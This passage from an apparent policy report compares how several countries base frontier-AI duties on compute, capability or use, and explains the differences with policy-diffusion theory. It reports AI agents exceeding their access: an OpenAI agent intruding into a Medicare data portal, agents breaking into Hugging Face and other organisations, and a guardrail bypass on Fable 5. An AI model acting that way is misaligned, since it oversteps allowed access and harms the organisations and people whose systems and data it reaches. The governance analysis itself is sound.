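| Biometrics | Yes | Only in criminal investigation and arrest | Yes |
| Other police work | Yes | No | Yes |
| Courts | Yes | No | Yes |
| Schools | Yes | Yes | No |
| Energy, water and transport | Yes | Yes | No |
| Migration and border control | Yes | No | No |
| Moderating and ranking online content | No | No | Yes |

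All three lists include decisions about individuals. South Korea's list is closer to the EU's on infrastructure and schools, and Canada's was closer on police and courts. Canada's class for online content has no counterpart in the final EU law. The European Parliament had proposed one for the largest social media platforms in June 2023, a few months before the Canadian minister's letters.

Matching entries for hiring prove little about influence, since any government worried about unfair software would think of it. South Korea's duties are better evidence, because the ministry's drafts expressly relate them to the EU Act, as well as to American and Korean standards. South Korea and Canada both left out much of the EU's enforcement. A company must put a high-risk system through a conformity assessment before selling it in the EU, and can face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide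 turnover. South Korea requires no such assessment, and its much smaller fines are on hold. Canada's minister would have been able to halt a dangerous system, but only once harm was imminent.

### The ASEAN guide

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which includes Singapore, published its *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* in February 2024. It is voluntary advice for organisations that design, develop or deploy AI and follows the structure of Singapore's 2020 framework for business.

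Under the guide, an organisation judges how likely a use is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be, then decides how closely people should supervise the system. The guide has no fixed list of high-risk uses. A bank might let software choose which articles to show on its website without anyone checking the choices, but have an employee approve each mortgage refusal. As in Singapore's guidance for agents, a more capable model would not change the rating.

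ASEAN added a guide on generative AI in 2025 which, like its earlier guide, closely resembles Singapore's. Neither ASEAN guide sets a capability threshold or advises a developer to withhold a model with dangerous knowledge. Like Singapore's guidance, they mostly address businesses that use models built elsewhere.

### Australia's change of trigger

Australia is not one of the five countries, but within about two years its government moved from basing duties on how AI is used towards basing them on what a model can do. In September 2024 its industry minister, Ed Husic, proposed mandatory guardrails for AI in "high-risk settings", with four weeks for public comment (Australian Government, 2024). The ten guardrails included testing, human control and record-keeping, and would have applied mainly to systems whose foreseeable uses could cause serious harm. Even this original proposal was not purely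 use-based, because it also covered advanced general-purpose models on the grounds that nobody could foresee all their uses.

The Australian government did not turn its proposed guardrails into law. The Productivity Commission, its economic advisory body, recommended pausing the proposal until officials had worked out which gaps existing laws left. The Policymaker's *Making AI safe, responsible and productive for Australia* argued that this work should refine the guardrails, not postpone them. The National AI Plan that followed relied on existing laws and a new AI Safety Institute. In the plan's safety section, *Keep Australians safe*, the government promised continued support for regulators and police.

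In July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory standards in the Australian Government's *AI in Australia's interests*. White & Case, in its *Australian AI Update*, calls this a policy reversal and expects legislation early in 2027. The specific commitments at that stage concerned copyright and data centres.

Duties for frontier developers came after an intrusion. In June an OpenAI agent had entered an older Medicare data portal and gained access to files that were not public, but the government did not learn of it until September. On 10 November ministers announced that new protections would "apply to all frontier AI companies that wish to operate in Australia", in a joint statement quoted in iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six duties. Companies would have to:

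- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks from their models
- allow independent evaluation of the models
- notify the government rapidly of incidents
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to updated standards as the technology changes

All six reflect advice that a parliamentary committee had sent Albanese on 12 October. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluations and a new regulator would enforce the duties. The British Parliament's business committee proposed the same division of labour eight days later.

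The ministers described frontier AI as the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge, but did not say how the law would identify them or what a company must do if an evaluator finds a dangerous ability. Piper Alderman notes that the test for identifying frontier models could be based on computation, capability, revenue or something else. The duty to publish a framework might bring the companies' own thresholds into Australian regulation, as in California, but only if the law requires a framework to contain thresholds and a company to follow them.

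A government review of the intrusion also suggested a criminal offence of "failure to prevent", which a developer would commit if its model caused harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop. Because liability would arise after the damage, it could cover harms that no list of uses or abilities had anticipated, but it would come too late to protect the victims.

Australia handles ordinary uses of AI separately. In the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*, ministers outlined work to make AI safer for the public, including young people. GovTech Review's *Government's AI safety priorities announced* reports that the Attorney-General will lead work on a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies. An agency that uses a modest model to decide someone's benefits could therefore face new rules, even though the model's supplier would not count as a frontier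 company.

### Two models in five countries

Two hypothetical models show why it matters whether duties depend on capability or use. The first was trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and matches trained virologists on a test of dangerous biology, but its developer offers it to the public only as a translation app. The second is a small language model, trained with 10²² FLOP, that ranks job applicants for an employer and has no useful knowledge of pathogens.

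| Country | Translation model | Hiring model |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Probably the frontier duty: risk management, incident monitoring and documents for the minister | High-impact duties, including an explanation plan and human oversight |
| Japan | Voluntary: the Hiroshima code covers weapons risks, and the evaluation guide covers harmful output | Voluntary: the evaluation guide includes fairness checks |
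| Singapore | Voluntary: tests of the app's accuracy and of undesirable content; no threshold for the model | Voluntary: tests for biased decisions |
| Canada | Voluntary: signatories to the 2023 code assess foreseeable harms, add safeguards and commission outside audits | Voluntary federal advice for managers; in Ontario, all but small employers must disclose the use of AI in public job advertisements |
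| UK | Voluntary: the developer sets thresholds, prepares safeguards and tells the government if the model reaches one | Existing equality and data protection law |

General laws against discrimination also protect job applicants in the other countries, to varying degrees. Only South Korea has a national AI law that imposes duties in both cases.

The translation model meets two of the three conditions for its frontier duty, since it has three times the required computation and is presumably state of the art. The biology result suggests that it also meets the third, the potential for broad and serious harm, but the developer might reply that the system on offer is a translation app. The duty would then depend on whether officials assess the model or the app. They should assess the model, because anyone who stole its weights could use it for more than translation.

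The British guidance is the only document in the table under which the score itself could trigger a planned response, and only if the score crossed a threshold the developer had chosen.

No frontier framework based on capability thresholds would restrict the hiring model. Under Australia's November plan, the first model's developer would very likely have duties, but the second model's would not.

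### Arguments over the trigger

A use-based rule has the advantage that officials can usually see the harm and find the organisation responsible. If an employer's tool shortlists 30 of every 100 men and 18 of every 100 equally qualified women, a regulator can count the difference and order a correction without predicting what a future model might do. The regulator also checks the tool on the task it is used for, whereas a model's biology score does not measure how it treats job applicants.

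Duties based on use work poorly against people who mean harm, because they do not announce what they are using a model for. A terrorist who asks a translation app about pathogens will not write a risk management plan as an operator would. These duties also come too late if someone steals a model during development. In the Medicare intrusion, the OpenAI agent was an intruder, not a tool that a health agency had chosen, so a rule on the use of AI in health care would have given duties to the agency but not to the agent's developer.

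Compute thresholds are easier to apply than either alternative, but compute becomes a less accurate measure of a model's ability every year. If efficiency triples each year, a rate Anthropic's scaling policy treats as normal, a developer could match the translation model a year later with 10²⁶ FLOP, and two years later with about 3.3 × 10²⁵, a third of the South Korean threshold. The law would then no longer cover a model that was just as dangerous.

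A count of training computation also leaves out the computation a model uses when it answers. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) note that this later computation has significantly improved how models handle complex problems. Their report, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, was written for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. It defines frontier AI by capability and sets no computation threshold, because the frontier also shifts with the tools and permissions that people give a model.

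That same shift makes capability hard to regulate. A model that fails a biology test alone might pass once someone connects it to laboratory software, so a result can go out of date even if the model doesn't change. Developers also get the results after training, when the weights can already be stolen. Written tests like the translation model's are easier than laboratory work, so legislators must either base a clear rule on a crude test or leave a phrase such as "substantial help" for officials and courts to interpret.

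The argument for basing duties on capability is still strongest where the harm would be very large and irreversible. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommend matching the response to the harm. For harms that happen often and spread fast, they prioritise quick containment. For harms that could be widespread and hard to reverse, they want tests for dangerous abilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance and a way to shut the system down. On this approach, the hiring model and the translation model should have different triggers, and a government does not need to choose one trigger for every model.

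Many governments could not yet run such a system. The same report assessed 24 countries, using public information up to August 2026, and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for limiting risks and controlling deployment, though the sample was not meant to represent all countries. A government without testers would have to rely on the developer's results, which would leave the developer judging itself again. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the people to carry out Australia's independent tests would come from.

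International statements tie duties to capability more than most national rules do. On 22 September 2026 Singapore's Prime Minister, Lawrence Wong, backed a statement that the leaders of Canada and Australia also signed, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. It called for mandatory testing before deployment, and for UN members to explore an institution that would convene governments when a model crossed a capability threshold. In November Canada and Japan endorsed the French-led declaration, which also stresses the need for legal frameworks to protect citizens if AI causes large-scale damage, Global News reports. Singapore, Canada and Japan have yet to define in their own rules a threshold that would trigger such a meeting.

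## Why did some governments adopt these concepts and others not?

All five governments signed the Seoul statement on dangerous capabilities. The UK had already advised developers to set thresholds, and South Korea put a compute threshold into law, but Japan, Singapore and Canada did neither.

### Four ways a policy can spread

Political scientists say that a policy diffuses when one government's choice depends on what others have already chosen. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a collection on the spread of free markets and democracy, distinguish four mechanisms. In coercion, a powerful country changes the costs and benefits for a weaker one, for instance by attaching conditions to a loan. In competition, governments match their rivals' policies for fear of losing investment or exports. In learning, officials change their minds about what works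 after seeing results elsewhere. In emulation, they adopt a policy because respected countries or experts consider it proper, even if nobody can show that it works. (Dolowitz and Marsh use "emulation" differently, for a degree of transfer.)

Sociologists have asked a similar question about organisations. In *The iron cage revisited*, first published in 1983, DiMaggio and Powell (2000) describe coercive, mimetic and normative pressures that make organisations in the same field more alike. An organisation may conform to please whoever controls its money, copy others when it is unsure what to do, or absorb the habits of a profession whose members move between employers. Harrison (2024) retells their example of WNET, a New York public television station, in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*. After WNET lost much of its government funding under President Reagan, it tried not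 to upset its critics in Washington, and consultants advised it to reorganise from the top down, so it came to look like any other broadcaster. Beckert (2010) points out in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited* that DiMaggio and Powell did not claim these pressures are stronger than those that make organisations differ.

Each mechanism leads to a prediction about frontier AI.

| Mechanism | Prediction | What would count against it |
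|---|---|---|
| Learning | Governments adopt thresholds after seeing them prevent harm | Adoption before there are any results |
| Competition | Governments avoid duties that might slow their own industry | A country that is catching up puts costly duties on its own developers |
| Coercion | Governments that depend on American models or trade do what Washington wants | A dependent government adopts rules that Washington opposes |
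| Emulation | Governments adopt the language and institutions of admired countries and experts, even if they do little with them | Governments with close ties to those experts ignore the idea |

Simmons and colleagues test all four against the possibility that each government simply decided for itself, in response to conditions at home.

### Conditions at home

A government might write rules for frontier developers only if its country has such developers. This fits Japan and Singapore, which had no signatories to the companies' Seoul commitments and wrote guidance mainly for businesses that build on other people's models. It does not fit Canada, which has not set thresholds even though Cohere is based there.

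The pattern of adoption fits the local developer's views a little better than it fits whether a country has a local developer at all. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, uses capability thresholds, while Canada's Cohere rejects them, and their governments' documents differ in the same way. But the British guidance and the Canadian code came out in 2023, before either company had published a framework. The companies may have followed their governments, or companies and governments may have listened to the same people.

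Each government's regulatory habits explain the legal form it chose better than they explain the content of its guidance. Japan and Singapore extended their existing voluntary guidelines, the UK left the law to sector regulators, and South Korea passed a statute and put the details in a decree. But although British and Japanese guidance is equally voluntary, only the UK asks developers to decide in advance when a model has become too dangerous.

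Hosting an international meeting may help explain why some governments adopted these concepts. The UK published its 2023 guidance for the Bletchley summit, and South Korea passed its AI Basic Act seven months after the Seoul summit. Japan's only advice on dangerous capabilities came from its G7 presidency, and Singapore's fullest discussion of them came from a conference it hosted. A host needs something to announce, and its officials spend months with the experts who promote these ideas. However, governments that already care about frontier AI are also more likely to offer to host. The Seoul summit also doesn't explain South Korea's compute figure, which the ministry took from American policy.

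### Learning and emulation

Simmons and colleagues count learning from a shared body of expert opinion as a form of learning, although it comes close to emulation. This is closer to what happened in Britain, where the government took advice from Paul Christiano and ARC. Learning in the strict sense, from results, does not explain the British guidance, because the companies' frameworks had none in October 2023.

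Close ties to experts were not enough in Canada, where Yoshua Bengio advises the safety institute but the government has set no capability thresholds.

Emulation explains the Seoul signatures better than it explains the guidance. Simmons and colleagues cite research on International Labour Organization treaties that guarantee welfare rights. Many countries ratified them, but welfare spending rose afterwards only in developed countries. Similarly, ministers from all five governments planned to work on thresholds for severe risks, but none of these governments has since published its own capability threshold. A shortage of money or skill could explain the welfare result, but it does not explain why the UK has no published threshold, because the UK has one of the best-equipped testing institutes in the world.

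The institutes spread much further than thresholds. All five countries now have one, and ITPro's *Reports* describes Australia as having mimicked the voluntary British model with its own institute. Institutes are easy to emulate because a government can set one up without requiring anything of companies.

### The June 2026 export restriction

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner access to two of its models. Mythos 5 is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and Fable 5 is a version for the public with extra guardrails. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order covered foreigners on Anthropic's staff in the United States. Anthropic could not screen out foreign users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

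*White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the order followed a warning from Amazon, which had found a way round Fable's guardrails that gave users Mythos-level abilities. Anthropic replied that the method was simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses. The department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for future models.

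The affected South Korean organisations were Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix, SK Telecom and the Korea Internet & Security Agency. They had joined Project Glasswing, Anthropic's scheme for letting vetted organisations use Mythos to defend themselves, only about ten days earlier. Shin (2026) reports in *US export controls on Mythos* that they had their credentials but had not yet started using the model in earnest.

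To establish coercion, Simmons and colleagues require a researcher to identify the powerful actor, show that it favoured the policy, and trace how it exerted its influence. The June order meets only part of this test. It showed that Washington could cut off its allies overnight, but it was meant to keep hacking tools from foreigners and made no demands about other countries' AI laws.

Even so, the order changed South Korean policy. On 16 July the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, promised a domestic model specialising in cybersecurity by the end of the year. The Korea Times' *Korea to launch sovereign AI for cybersecurity this year* (2026) reports that his ministry was also preparing a law to let ethical hackers probe companies' systems without consent under certain conditions. Four days later Bae said governments would increasingly want to control frontier models, which he called "almost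 like nuclear weapons".

Matching Mythos would be much harder than fine-tuning an existing model. Bae estimated that matching it would take about 10,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, costing roughly 3.5 trillion won ($2.37 billion) (The Korea Times, *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year*, 2026). Domestic developers were receiving support equivalent to 500–735 chips, and the ministry had not yet persuaded the rest of the government to pay for more. Ha Jung-woo, who took charge of the presidential AI council's work in August, said the export controls could return at any time (Nam, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*, 2026).

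South Korea responded to its dependence mainly by trying to build models. If it succeeds, its frontier duty may apply to a Korean company for the first time, and the ministry enforcing the duty will also have funded the model. Canada drew a similar lesson. After the order, Prime Minister Mark Carney warned about relying on a handful of AI tools, according to Business Standard's *Restrictions on Anthropic underscore need for sovereign AI*. Germany's digital minister said in Montreal that Germany's AI alliance with Canada was "very much" about avoiding dependence on the United States and China, CityNews reported.

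### Trade pressure from Washington

President Trump has used trade pressure against foreign digital rules more directly. In June 2025 he broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax within days. That November, South Korea promised in a joint statement with the United States on trade and security that its digital laws would not discriminate against American companies.

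This trade pressure can explain at most part of what happened, because Canada's AI bill lapsed two weeks before Trump returned to office in January 2025, and South Korea's Assembly had passed its Act in December 2024. The pressure could have discouraged Canada from reviving the bill or encouraged South Korea to put off fines, but both governments had domestic reasons for these choices.

American objections to the South Korean law had mixed results. ITIF, the Washington think tank that opposed the compute threshold, also wanted the Assembly to remove the revenue and user thresholds that decide which foreign companies must appoint a local representative. It argued that the same criteria should apply to foreign and domestic companies. The government kept both thresholds. It granted a grace period on fines, which ITIF had requested, but Korean businesses had requested one too. It is hard to establish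 whether American negotiators ever raised the frontier duty itself, because the two governments do not publish records of their talks.

### Fear of falling behind

Bae made the competitive argument most clearly on 16 September, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower development. He wrote that a country that is ahead can adjust its pace, but one still catching up "cannot afford to slow down", according to The Korea Times' *Korea cannot afford to slow down AI development*. He also wanted safety work to keep up with the technology.

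South Korea's frontier duty is consistent with that position. The compute threshold was probably well above what any Korean company had used to train a model, so the duty could reassure the public without burdening domestic developers. Meanwhile, according to ITIF, the government raised its AI budget from 3.3 trillion won to 10.1 trillion won in 2026.

But fear of slowing a domestic industry cannot explain why the five governments chose differently, because all five want their economies to gain from AI. The fear better explains why none of them has made a developer hold back a dangerous model.

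### Did the 2026 incidents matter more than the templates?

By October 2026, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, including the attack on Hugging Face. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* also reports two sets of incidents at Anthropic and one each at Meta and Google. None of the companies had faced a penalty.

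Several of these break-ins happened while developers or their contractors were testing how well models could hack, as frontier frameworks call for. At Anthropic, a misunderstanding with its testing partner had left models connected to the internet, as Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains. Rules that apply only from release would have come too late to prevent these break-ins. A government that learned from them would want rules for testing and internal use, where company frameworks often cover containment in less detail than they cover release.

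In Britain the incidents changed what ministers would say. In early August the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Reuters that he would consider compulsory testing before deployment if it helped keep the public safe. Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026) presents his October warning to developers as a response to OpenAI's agents and to Anthropic's decision to hold back a model. Yet Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, found "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" in his plans. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, she said that even incident-reporting rules might apply only to the victims. The companies' templates had at least led to official advice for developers in 2023. The incidents led to much more activity, but most of it went into defending hospitals,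 utilities and government systems.

Some measures that look like reactions to the incidents came earlier. Japan revised its AI policy on 14 July and Bae promised his cybersecurity model on 16 July. OpenAI disclosed later that month that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Both governments were reacting to Mythos's capabilities, and Bae was also reacting to the American order.

The incidents had the greatest effect outside the five countries. In Australia, ministers announced plans for binding duties on frontier developers about two months after learning of the Medicare intrusion. Simmons and colleagues note that policymakers often reason from the cases that come most easily to mind, and an intrusion into a country's own health system is easy to recall. The incident gave ministers a reason to act, and their plan's duty to publish a safety framework draws on what companies were already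 doing.

Even there, the incidents were only one influence. The calls for slower development had also come in September, and a researcher who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI had accused the two companies of gambling with people's lives. Nobody can say how ministers would have reacted to the break-ins without those warnings.

### What five countries can prove

The studies in Simmons and colleagues' collection compare many countries over many years. One found that developing countries were much more likely to sign an investment treaty once their main competitors had done so. Five countries are too few for that kind of test, because six yes-or-no factors, such as hosting a summit or having a frontier developer, can combine in 64 ways, and five countries can show at most five of those combinations.

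The Japanese and Singaporean governments have said little about what they considered and rejected. Their lack of thresholds could reflect an independent choice, since neither had a frontier developer to regulate, but it could also reflect a wish to attract foreign developers. Drafting records would help explain this more than adding a few more countries to the comparison.

### Capture or borrowed expertise?

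Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, made this accusation in September 2026, after Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the US government to loosen competition law so that companies could cooperate on safety. Gomez called the request a red flag and accused a few Silicon Valley companies of trying to "pull up the ladder behind them". France's finance minister, Roland Lescure, also said that the leading companies wanted to slow everyone else down and stay ahead, CityNews reported.

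The official rules in the five countries give little support to the ladder theory, which holds that large AI companies back safety rules to keep out smaller competitors. Most of the rules are voluntary, and South Korea's compute threshold is far above what a start-up could afford to reach. There is more evidence of a subtler form of capture, in which companies continue to judge themselves. British officials showed their 2023 paper to the companies before publishing it and let them set their own thresholds, as they still do three years later.

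Like the large American developers, Gomez has an interest in the rules. Rules based on today's technology would suit Cohere, which rejects capability thresholds. The Canadian government has set no such thresholds and is investing in Cohere, but its code predates the investment, so the similarity in their positions is not evidence that the investment shaped the code.

The governments' borrowing looks sensible, because in 2023 the companies had the models and employed many of the people who understood them. A non-profit had also contributed much to the idea of thresholds, and the British officials who borrowed it asked for outside checks that Anthropic had not promised. Leaving the decisions with the companies is harder to defend now that the UK has its own expert testers.

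Companies can still influence governments that have no published thresholds. In June, Amazon's chief executive passed a warning to officials, which set off a "frenzied process" (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*) that ended with Anthropic models going offline worldwide. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could publish technical criteria so that developers know what would concern it. With such criteria, Anthropic could have argued that Fable fell below the threshold, and outsiders could have checked whether Amazon was right.
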